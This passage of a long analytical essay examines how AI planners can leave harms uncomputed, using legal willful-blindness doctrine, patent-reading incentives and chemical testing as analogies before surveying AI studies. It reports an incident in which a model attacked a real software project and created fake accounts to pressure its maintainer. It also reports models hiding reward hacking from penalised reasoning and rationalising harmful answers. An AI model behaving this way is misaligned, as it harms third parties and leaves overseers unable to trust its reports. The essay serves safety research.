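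The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four, partly because of the incentives a different ruling would create. If only positive knowledge counted, deliberate ignorance would be a defense, and the majority had no doubt that drug traffickers "would make the most of it". It thought many couriers could probably testify truthfully that they had no positive knowledge of their load. It also pointed to the number of appeals involving people who had avoided looking in a car, suitcase or package. Those cases show that people avoided looking, but not how much of this avoidance the law caused, since traffickers have other reasons to tell couriers as little as possible.

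Judge Anthony Kennedy's dissent argued that avoiding the truth is blameworthy only if one already has good reason to suspect it. For example, a child whose mother hands over a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home unopened, but the child is innocent unless aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) adopted a similar requirement. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, had copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's products carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer infringed any US patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. The attorney missed SEB's patent and reported that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.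 Like the prosecutor who chooses which tests to order, Pentalpha got an honest report from an investigation it had weakened.

The Court held that a person is willfully blind to a fact if two conditions are met:

1. The person believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha met both. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, partly because that test required no active effort to avoid knowing. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter, and objected that willful blindness "is not knowledge".

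The gas plan meets neither condition, because the predictor has never considered the guard's death and nothing in the system acts to avoid learning about it. A planner that has learned to skip a check comes closer to meeting the second condition, but it may still fail the first. In the 15-point example, the planner gains by skipping the check when the chance of harm is only 10%, which is not a high probability. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, also rules out convicting people who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The doctrine targets people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it, so it would miss a system whose ignorance came from selection.

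### Why reading a patent could cost money

A US patent holder can win damages from a company that had never heard of the patent. A judge may increase the damages up to threefold, but courts have generally reserved this for willful infringement, which requires knowledge of the patent. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik, 2021) puts the median damages award at around $10 million, so knowing about the patent could cost a typical infringer as much as $20 million more.

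This rule is milder than the threshold penalty because ignorant companies still have to pay the basic damages. Reading patents also helps a company that finds a problem early, because it can buy a license or change its design. But reading hurts a company that finds a patent, honestly concludes that its product doesn't infringe, and then loses in court.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 10% chance of infringing a patent, with basic damages of $10 million. A company that doesn't read patents pays $1 million on average. If it does read them, it spots half of the infringements and fixes each for $2 million, but misjudges the other half and pays damages. If courts don't increase damages for willfulness, reading lowers the average cost to $0.6 million. If they always triple damages for companies that knew about the patent, reading raises it to $1.6 million.

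Unlike in the 15-point example, a harsher penalty strengthens the reason not to look, because companies that look sometimes misjudge what they find.

The 1983 ruling in *Underwater Devices v. Morrison-Knudsen* added another cost. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that a company with actual notice of someone else's patent had a duty to take care not to infringe it, which included getting competent legal advice before going ahead. Around 2003, a formal opinion cost between $20,000 and $100,000 per patent. If a company's engineers had read 50 patents that might apply to a product, opinions on all of them would have cost $1 million to $5 million.

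### How many engineers stopped reading

Lawyers understood this incentive and gave advice accordingly. Lemley and Tangri (2003), in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game*, wrote that for a potential infringer "ignorance is bliss" (quoted in a Stanford Law School summary). In 2009, the head of a computer industry association, quoted by Sandrik, wrote that in-house patent attorneys had "routinely discouraged, if not forbidden" engineers and designers from reading patents.

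The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, heard similar accounts in 2002 at hearings with more than 300 panelists. According to the FTC's *To Promote Innovation* (2003), some participants said they didn't read competitors' patents because they feared triple damages. The FTC warned that this could lead companies to duplicate research and could spoil their plans to avoid infringement. The National Research Council's *A Patent System for the 21st Century* (2004) also objected that proving willfulness is expensive because it requires searching for evidence of the defendant's state of mind.

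These accounts are good evidence that the advice existed and that the damages rule was a reason for it. Since they are testimony rather than a count, they give little indication of how many people followed it.

Survey evidence is more mixed. In an article for IPWatchdog (2013), the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette described a survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers. Sixty-four percent had read patents, and only three researchers (about 1%) might have been avoiding them out of concern about willful infringement. A commenter objected that anyone who knew to avoid patents for this reason would also know not to admit it. Such concealment could hide some avoidance, but it doesn't explain why most of the researchers said they had read patents.

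A later survey by Ouellette found that 37% of researchers in electronics and software had been told not to read patents, according to Stanford Law School. Concern about willful infringement was greater in those fields than in biotechnology or chemistry. Across all fields, though, few researchers avoided reading patents for fear of extra liability.

The 37% and the 1% measure different things, because an engineer can receive an instruction and ignore it, or follow it without knowing the reason. If AI researchers follow instructions this way, a company's policy can reduce inquiry even if nobody in the laboratory wants to stay ignorant. A survey of researchers' motives could miss this.

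People also have reasons unrelated to damages for ignoring patents. One hardware company's representative told the FTC that more than 10,000 parties held over 90,000 patents related to microprocessors. Checking them all would be impractical even if knowledge carried no penalty. The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* reports a survey in which only 5% of academic bench scientists regularly checked for patents related to their research, although academics have less reason than companies to worry about triple damages. So some of the ignorance in industry would probably exist under any damages rule.

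I think the patent record is evidence of a real effect that varied by field. The rule clearly led some lawyers to discourage reading patents, especially in electronics and software, where a product may involve thousands of them. In fields where patents contain useful recipes and fewer apply to each product, most researchers seem to have kept reading them.

### What the reforms changed

In 2007, the Federal Circuit's *Seagate* decision abolished the duty to seek legal advice and required patent holders to show that an infringer had acted despite an objectively high likelihood of infringing a valid patent. A company could now avoid higher damages with a reasonable defense that its lawyers thought of only during the lawsuit. In 2011, Congress barred patent holders from using a company's failure to get legal advice as proof of willfulness. Both changes made reading patents less risky.

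*Halo v. Pulse* (2016) partly reversed this. The Supreme Court rejected the *Seagate* test as too rigid and gave judges more freedom to raise damages in egregious cases. What the company knew or intended at the time mattered more again. *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* (Jacobsen, Prugo and Sullivan, 2020) reports that some organizations responded by prohibiting the review of other companies' patents.

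Sandrik examined 260 willfulness decisions from 2010 to 2020. Courts found willful infringement in 110 of them, raised damages in 70 and tripled damages in 16. After *Halo*, the share of decisions that found willfulness rose by about 28 percentage points. The share of those findings that led to higher damages rose by only about 9 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Sandrik concludes that telling engineers to ignore patents is unnecessary and perhaps bad advice. The invented example above supports this. Even if courts had tripled damages in all 70 cases, the rate would be 27%, and at that rate the company that reads patents would expect to pay about $0.87 million, still less than the $1 million it would expect to pay without reading. But the rate may be higher for companies that knew about the patent, and Sandrik acknowledges that the threat of higher damages can also affect settlements,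 which don't appear in court decisions.

The rarity of tripled damages also limits the comparison with training. With sixteen awards in about a decade, most companies would have had no direct experience to learn from, so the advice probably spread because lawyers anticipated the penalty. An AI system in training might be penalized thousands of times, and could learn to avoid the penalty without anticipating it.

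Sandrik's data cover court decisions, so they can't show whether *Seagate* led engineers to read more patents or *Halo* led them to read fewer.

Courts have also started to treat a refusal to read patents as possible willful blindness. In *Motiva v. HTC* (2019), the patent holder alleged that HTC had told its employees not to review other people's patents. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Willful Blindness* explains that the judge found this allegation sufficient for the willfulness claim to proceed. He didn't decide whether HTC had been willfully blind. In another case that year, a court rejected a claim of willful blindness against a company that had ignored emails offering it patents.

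The *Motiva* ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's first condition. A large electronics company might be almost certain that its products infringe some patent without suspecting that they infringe any particular one. The developers of an AI planner could be in the same position if they knew that some of its plans contained overlooked harms but didn't know which ones.

To make it safe for companies to read patents, the FTC proposed allowing higher damages only after written notice from the patent holder or for deliberate copying of an invention known to be patented. *Enhancing Patent Damages* (Karshtedt, 2018) instead proposes allowing higher damages against companies that recklessly fail to search for patents. The FTC's approach removes the reward for ignorance but gives companies no new reason to search. Karshtedt's does give them one, but courts would have to decide how much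 searching is enough in industries with very different numbers of patents.

### Chemicals that companies didn't have to test

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical posed a substantial risk. But companies generally had no duty to look for such information.

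A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance and submit any test data it had. It didn't have to run tests first, and it could start production if the agency took no action in time. A chemical whose risks no one had examined could therefore go into production much like one known to have no risks.

The EPA could order tests only through a slow rulemaking process. It first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities and many people or much of the environment might be exposed. Showing a possible risk could be difficult without the data the tests were supposed to provide.

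In 1998, the EPA reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals made in or imported into the United States at more than a million pounds a year. It found no publicly available basic toxicity data for 43% of them, and a full set of basic data for only 7%. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data.

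One would expect these figures if the duty to report discouraged testing, but also if companies didn't want to pay for tests that nobody required. A basic set of tests cost about $200,000 per chemical, and competitors selling the same chemical could benefit from the results for free. Companies may also have feared that bad results would lead to lawsuits or lost customers, whether or not they had to report them to the EPA.

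Some of the missing public data may have existed in company files. In the early 1990s, the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their files for risk information they should have reported, and received thousands of studies. Those companies had the information but had not reported it, which is closer to a reporter hiding a computed harm than to a predictor never working one out.

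Isolating the effect of the reporting duty would require comparing similar companies with and without it, or comparing testing before and after it took effect. National totals aren't enough. Events after 1998 suggest that the duty wasn't the main obstacle to basic testing. The EPA asked companies to volunteer data on widely used chemicals, with the prospect of mandatory testing if they didn't, and they agreed to cover more than 2,200 even though the duty to report substantial risks remained in force.

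Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous, for example when it needs data to evaluate the risk. It must also decide on each new chemical before production starts, and must impose restrictions if it has too little information to judge the risk. But the amendments didn't require a minimum set of test data for every new chemical, so a company can still submit a notice without running any tests.

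The European Union had gone further in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, which contains an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year generally has to register it, with safety data, before selling it. Larger quantities require more data. By 2018, the last major deadline for existing chemicals, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

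In the 15-point example, a rule like this would reduce the score for an unchecked plan from 15 to zero, while a full check would still earn 13.5 on average. Checking would then score higher than not checking, even though the rule doesn't estimate how likely the harm is. REACH shows that regulators can obtain data on a large scale by making it a condition of sale. It doesn't show how much of the earlier gap in data came from a wish to avoid knowledge, because the same requirement would also overcome a reluctance to pay for tests.

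Companies prepare their own registrations and can sometimes use data on similar chemicals instead of running new tests. Many registrations turned out to be inadequate, and in 2020 the European Commission raised from 5% to 20% the minimum share that the European Chemicals Agency must check. The standard requirements also leave some harms untested, such as effects on reproduction for chemicals registered at less than ten tonnes a year.

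## Experiments on language models

Researchers can give a language model the same decision hundreds of times and change one condition at a time, whereas they can't rerun the history of the chemical industry without the duty to report risks. Language models also resemble the vault's planner more closely than companies or dictators do, because training has shaped their habits by reward. Some experiments offer a trained model a safety check and record whether the model uses it. Others reward a model for harmful behavior and record how its written reasoning changes.

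### Whether models ask for the safety report

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces SAFE, a benchmark that gives models a choice much like the planner's. A model plays a professional who is about to deploy an AI system, such as a clinical director introducing a triage assistant. The model can inspect safety evidence first or deploy immediately. If it inspects the evidence, it then decides whether to halt, proceed or proceed with a partial fix. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancelled deployment scores zero.

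The 900 scenarios cover five professional fields and every combination of these conditions:

- The chance that inspection reveals a problem is 10%, 40% or 70%.
- The problem has one of four levels of severity, from a mislabeled setting that affects nobody to a bias against a protected group.
- Inspecting costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or it may trigger a mandatory review and lead to cancellation.
- The evidence is a named report on offer, a report that may exist somewhere in the records, or a mass of background records.

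Four models answered each scenario five times. When a named report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.3%, GPT-5.5 68.4% and o3, the oldest of the four, 48.3%.

The severity of past problems had the strongest effect on inspection. The inspection rate rose from 15% when past problems had been negligible to 89% when they were severe for o3, and from 51% to 98% for Sonnet 4.6. Inspection fell as the point penalty for inspecting rose, though it barely changed for Opus 4.8. The stated chance of a problem had a much smaller effect. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet 4.6.

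The payoffs suggest that probability should have mattered more. A failed launch scores 250 points less than a successful one, so by the earlier formula, q(L − v), a check gains 150q points before subtracting the points spent on it. That is 15 points at a 10% chance of a problem and 105 points at 70%. A model that maximized its score would give up 30 or even 60 points for the check at 70%, but neither amount at 10%. This assumes that every problem makes the launch fail. The prompts don't say how likely a problem is to do so, and a mislabeled setting presumably wouldn't, so the models' strong response to severity is reasonable. Their weak response to probability is harder to justify, particularly since they weighed expected gains against expected losses in almost all of their explanations.

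When models found a problem serious enough to call for a halt, they halted 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Tafveez treats looking and responding as separate traits, partly because Opus 4.8 looked most often but halted after only 53% of its inspections. But half of the scenarios called for a halt, so a model that inspects almost everything should halt about half the time. The other models skipped more of the minor problems, so a larger share of their inspections found serious ones.

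### The price of looking and the duty that follows

In Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictator game, participants often left the recipient's payoffs hidden when knowing them could have made a selfish choice harder to justify. Language models might similarly avoid evidence that would oblige them to act. Tafveez tested this in 50 scenarios, varying the cost of the evidence and the consequences of finding a problem. In some versions, the model was free to decide how to use the finding. In others, it had to address the problem before deploying, with or without a warning that this might delay or cancel the project.

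| Model | Free check | Free check, but a finding may cancel the project | Check costs 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |

Deducting points for the check had by far the largest effect. Without the warning about cancellation, the duty to fix problems had little effect, and o3 still made the free check 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 96%. When the check took 60 points, adding the duty increased inspection from 33% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 92% for Opus 4.8, whereas a wish to avoid obligations would have reduced it. Tafveez suggests that mentioning duties may make the check look like a required procedure. This might also explain why three of the models inspected almost every time when the request itself could trigger a review and cancellation.

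Tafveez concludes that cost and threats to the payoff explain avoidance better than a preference not to know. That seems right as a claim about motive, but a threshold penalty doesn't depend on any dislike of duties. It removes a plan's value once the system finds harm, and the warning about cancellation creates the same risk. With that warning, o3 skipped a free check 60% of the time, compared with 14% when the duty came without it. This is the closest SAFE comes to the incentive in the 15-point example, and one model in four responded strongly.

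SAFE still gives models less incentive to avoid looking for problems than a threshold penalty would, because a failed launch loses 150 points whether or not the model looked. An overlooked problem therefore lowers the score, much as it would under an expected-harm penalty. Testing a threshold penalty would require deducting the 150 points only when a model had seen the problem and deployed anyway.

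A planner with no motive to stay ignorant may still leave a harm uncomputed if checking for it takes points off the score. Skipping the check may be sensible, but the harm stays just as unknown. By the calculation above, a check that takes off 60 points is worth running only when the chance of a problem exceeds 40%. In the vault, a very small deduction might be enough to prevent the check, since the predictor gains nothing by tracing the gas into the corridor. Under a threshold penalty, the deduction also adds to what the planner already gains by not looking, so in the 15-point example a one-point deduction would raise that gain from 1.5 points to 2.5.

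The form of the evidence mattered mainly in close cases. Across the benchmark, 74% to 97% of matched scenarios had the same outcome however Tafveez presented the evidence. But where models had skipped a mass of background records, describing the evidence instead as a report that might exist led them to inspect 48% to 80% of the time, even though the chance and severity of a problem were the same. The evidence in the gas plan is more like the background records, since the predictor would have to combine a floor plan with a roster, and neither is labeled as safety evidence.

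None of the explanations for skipping described ignorance as an advantage. This is weak evidence about motives, because the explanations often left out what had changed the decision. After the switch to a possible report, only 20% to 68% of explanations mentioned it. By contrast, when Tafveez raised the probability of a problem, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase at least 92% of the time but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

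Tafveez acknowledges that SAFE measures decisions and explanations, not underlying motives, and notes several other limits. The highest severity level changes the type of harm as well as its size, and adds legal risk. Tafveez picked some of the 50 scenarios in the cost and duty test because models rarely inspected in them, so the percentages in the table don't describe the benchmark as a whole. The most important limit for uncomputed harm is that every prompt names the check, its cost and the chance of a problem, so SAFE doesn't test whether a model notices unprompted that it is missing something, as the predictor would have to do with the corridor.

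### An attack the model called harmful when asked

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, provides evidence from a longer, less scripted task. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

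Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it direct questions.

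After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but even after all 16 it attacked in every run in which it continued the task. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, so its better behavior may not carry over to real use. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

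The mismatch could mean that the model never inferred the harm during the task, or that it inferred the harm and carried on. A correct answer to a direct question shows only that the model can infer the harm when the question prompts it to. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model had enough information to infer the harm but may never have done so.

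But a missing inference doesn't explain the replays very well. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it hadn't realized that the maintainer was real, telling it so should have reduced the attacks, but 16 additions that gave it information made no difference. Adding a section that told it not to attack did reduce the attacks, although it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's errors also favored continuing. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, even though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument from the model's answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Some imbalance is natural, since the maintainer was not simulated and there were good arguments for that conclusion. Still, the imbalance and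 the replays together suggest that Mythos 5 often failed to heed a conclusion that was available to it. The runs in which the model never mentions harm remain ambiguous.

### Reasoning after training rewards harm

The models in SAFE and the AISI replays had already finished training, so those studies don't show how the models' habits arose. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that ordinary reward can produce such behavior. Baum analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if breaking a rule adds 20 points, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 100 points, then breaking the rule gains 10 points on average, so training favors it. Baum also argues that, even if the reasoning itself is never scored,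 training can favor motivated reasoning, in which the model argues for a conclusion it already leans toward.

The same argument applies to reasoning that never mentions the harm. A model that considers the harm and argues it away takes the same action as one that doesn't consider it, and both earn the same reward, so rewarding only the action doesn't determine which habit develops. That may depend on how the model reasoned before training, or on whether anything else affects the score, such as a penalty for long reasoning. By contrast, when developers train a planner against a filter, the two habits earn different scores, because only a harm that the predictor has worked out lowers the plan's score.

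Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models used arguments to dismiss harms. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what earns reward. In one setting they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In four others they rewarded a preference for risky, safe, immediate or delayed options. They then tested each trained model with a prompt containing written principles that demanded the opposite of what training had rewarded.

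As training went on, the models followed the principles less and their reasoning increasingly twisted or played down what the principles required. One model's reasoning was that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. A larger model scored the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). As a check, one of the researchers also scored 50 examples from one setting. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46.

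This experiment could hardly have produced harm that the model never worked out, because the principles for the harmful requests required it to reason about the user's intent and the potential risks before it could dismiss them. In the other four settings, the model had to give the answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. It also appeared whether they had trained a model toward caution and asked for risk or trained it toward risk and asked for caution, so it doesn't depend on the trained behavior being harmful.

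*Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that have to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, contains an even clearer example of an agent reaching a conclusion and then abandoning it. In one run, the agent acknowledges that a statement is false and later decides that it isn't a lie. A penalty on computed falsehoods should apply to this agent, since its reasoning contains the conclusion that the statement is false. In practice, that depends on whether the penalty counts a conclusion that the agent later argues itself out of.

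In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) describe the closest case to harm that a model doesn't consider. They trained some copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and being honest. They then rewarded both the original model and these copies for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems, and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain form.

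The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. Constitution training slowed this rise but didn't prevent it. The copies with that training reached 60% after 60 steps and about the same rate as the original model after 120.

The written reasoning differed much more than the answers. The copies with constitution training argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. It often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimization problem and gave no justification.

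This contrast fits the idea that a model's earlier habits determine which kind of reasoning survives training. Constitution training had taught the copies to consider the rules, and they kept doing so after the rules no longer controlled their answers. The original model had less of this habit, but it could recognize harm in some circumstances, since before this training it gave no harmful answers to the same kind of request in plain form. It may therefore have stopped working out that its answers were harmful, or it may only have stopped writing this down.

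The experiment is a poor test of harm that the predictor never works out, for two reasons. First, a usable answer to a request for a weapon has to describe a weapon, so the model must work out most of what makes the answer dangerous. The guard's death, by contrast, is a by-product that the predictor can ignore entirely. Second, the reward didn't penalize knowing about the harm, so a model that concluded its answer would hurt someone, and gave it anyway, scored as well as one that never considered whether it would.

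Khursheed and colleagues also tried reminding the trained models of their constitution, either in the prompt or at the start of the reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. If the rules had merely stopped coming up in the models' reasoning, a reminder should have helped more. In these models, too, the main failure seems to be that the rules no longer affected the answers even when they came up.

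### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In one small Google run, the training signal did reach the model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote while thinking. Taking a shortcut, often called reward hacking, means earning reward without doing the task as intended. The run didn't contribute to any production model. Figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

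During training, features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to those shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough estimate, if shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, then 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen them fall by about 10% while the total grew by a quarter.

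Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the model's thoughts, so that the training signal no longer applied to them directly. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because the published comparison covers only what the model wrote. The two runs could also have differed by chance.

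The run resembles the stage at which training reaches the predictor, in that a penalty meant to change what the system does also changed how it reports what it does. But the model still earned reward through the shortcuts it stopped mentioning. To take a shortcut reliably, the model has to process whatever makes the shortcut work. So it very likely computed how to take the shortcut, though it may not have computed that its developers would object. A penalty on mentions can therefore teach a model to stop mentioning something while it still does all the computation that its actions depend on.

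A model's reasoning can also stop matching its behavior when training doesn't penalize what the reasoning mentions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier reward-hacking experiments with open models. Some runs included a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original outputs, and in those runs models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This may be because the penalty discourages changes to a long stretch of reasoning more strongly than a few changes to the solution.

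### Unspoken harm and uncomputed harm

In these training experiments, models played down a harm or left it unmentioned. A model could do either even if it had worked out the harm, and we can't always tell from the text alone whether it had.

| Harm | Written reasoning | Computation while choosing | Answer to a separate question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played down | Raises the harm and argues it away | Includes the harm | May admit or deny it |
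| Unspoken | Doesn't mention the harm | Includes the harm | May admit or deny it |
| Uncomputed | Doesn't mention the harm | Doesn't include the harm | May reveal it, because the question prompts the inference |

A system breaks a guarantee about its computed conclusions when it works out a harm and doesn't state it, but not when it never works out the harm. Google's result therefore supports the worry that penalties teach systems to hide what they have worked out, but it isn't evidence that penalties teach them to work out less.

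The missing measurement is how often a model detects a plan's harm while it trains under a threshold penalty. An experimenter could write a fixed set of plans like the gas plan, each causing harm as a by-product that the model can work out from documents in its prompt. The experimenter could ask a separate copy of the model about each plan to confirm that it can infer the harm. An internal readout, such as a function of the model's activations that detects when it has concluded that someone will be hurt, would then show how often the model infers the harm unprompted while evaluating a plan.

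The experimenter would train separate copies of the model with a threshold penalty, an expected-harm penalty and no penalty, and repeat the measurement on the same plans throughout training to separate changes in the predictor from changes in the planner. If the detection rate fell only under the threshold penalty, while the model's other forecasts stayed accurate, that would be direct evidence that the penalty had made the predictor work out fewer harmful consequences. If the rate on these plans held steady but the model proposed a growing number of plans whose harm it missed, training would have changed the planner instead.

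None of the studies above makes this measurement. Their evidence about what the models considered comes from written reasoning or answers.

If the readout stopped detecting harm, the model might have stopped working out the harm, or it might have begun to represent it in a form that the readout misses. Plans that work only because the guard dies would help distinguish these cases, because the model still has to work out the death to forecast them accurately. After training, the experimenter could refit the readout on such plans and apply it to plans where the death is a by-product. If it detected the death in the first group but not in the second, the model had probably stopped working out harms that its forecasts didn't need. The experimenter would also have to keep the refitted readout out of the penalty, because training against it could teach the model to represent the death in a form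 it doesn't detect.

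## Ways to counter the selection, and where each fails

Developers could guard against harms the predictor never works out without waiting for someone to run that experiment. The selection depends on four conditions: unexamined risks go unpenalized, the planner influences what gets checked, the penalty can change the predictor, and the planner favors the highest scores. Each of the seven measures discussed here acts on one or two of these conditions, and further search or training could get around most of them.

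### Charging for risks nobody has examined

Under a threshold penalty, an unexamined risk doesn't lower a plan's score, so the planner gains by skipping checks. Developers could instead subtract a measured estimate of the harm from the score of every unexamined plan. Auditors would investigate a random sample of plans much more thoroughly than the predictor does and record the share that would hurt someone. The amount subtracted would be that share times the size of the harm. This can remove the planner's gain from skipping a check, even if the measured share is somewhat too low.

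Auditors have to sample the plans that the planner would actually choose. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, 1.1% of all the plans that pass the filter are harmful, compared with 47% of those in the top group. Suppose a top-group plan is worth 15 points and the harm would be 100 points. A charge based on all the plans that pass takes off only 1.1 points. The planner still gains by skipping any further check, because it scores 13.9 without one and 7.9 on average with a perfect one. A charge based on the top group takes off 47 points, so the unchecked plan is no longer worth running. Auditors also have to repeat the audit as the search grows or training changes the planner.

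Separate rates for different kinds of plan would be more accurate, but training would then favor the kinds whose rates are underestimated. If auditors underestimate the risk of plans that use gas and overestimate the risk of plans that lock doors, the planner will come to favor gas.

Auditors also learn little about rare harms from sampling. If they investigate 1,000 plans and find no harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. If the penalty for unexamined plans were based on the observed rate of zero, plans would again score better when the predictor missed their harms. Using 0.3% instead, for a harm of 100,000 points, would take 300 points off every unexamined plan, even the harmless ones.

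ARC has studied a version of this problem for neural networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines low probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a known distribution. If the probability is far below 1/n, n random samples will almost always contain no examples, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The paper studies only the probability that a particular word or word fragment is a language model's top choice for what comes next. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internals beat naive sampling, and the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

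*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities as small as one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplying their conditional probabilities. For example, if each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance. The paper also proposes a way to score these estimates that accounts for both underestimates, which can hide a real failure, and overestimates, which can waste auditing effort.

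ARC's larger ambition, set out in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without running the model on concrete inputs. But the estimate needs a detector that decides which outputs count as catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* warns that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. The detector can also miss uncomputed harm without being fooled. If it follows consequences only as far as the vault door, as the predictor does, even a perfect estimate of how often plans trigger it will leave out the gas plan.

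David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, described further obstacles in May 2025, in posts that ARC recommends to readers interested in objections to its agenda. One obstacle is that a model's weights don't determine how often dangerous inputs occur. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt has three unusual properties at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in 8 of a trillion prompts. If they always occur together, they appear in 2 of 10,000 prompts, which is 25 million times as often.

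According to Matolcsi, ARC's response is that the estimate needs to reflect only the correlations the model itself has learned. Matolcsi couldn't explain what this standard means even after a year at ARC. The standard is also poorly suited to uncomputed harm, because if the model has never combined the floor plan with the roster, an estimate that matches what the model has learned may leave out the guard too.

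A later overview by an ARC researcher, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, argues that developers can learn about inputs from samples, because nobody has optimized nature to fool them, but shouldn't trust samples of the model's behavior. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network on random inputs more efficiently than sampling, but it has spent little time on real-world inputs. ARC also hopes to train models until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small. Matolcsi worries that training against an unreliable estimate would exploit its errors, as training against a faulty filter does. For now, the practical version of this measure is to audit sampled plans, which lets developers set a sensible penalty for common harms but not for very rare ones.

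### Fixing the questions and the budget in advance

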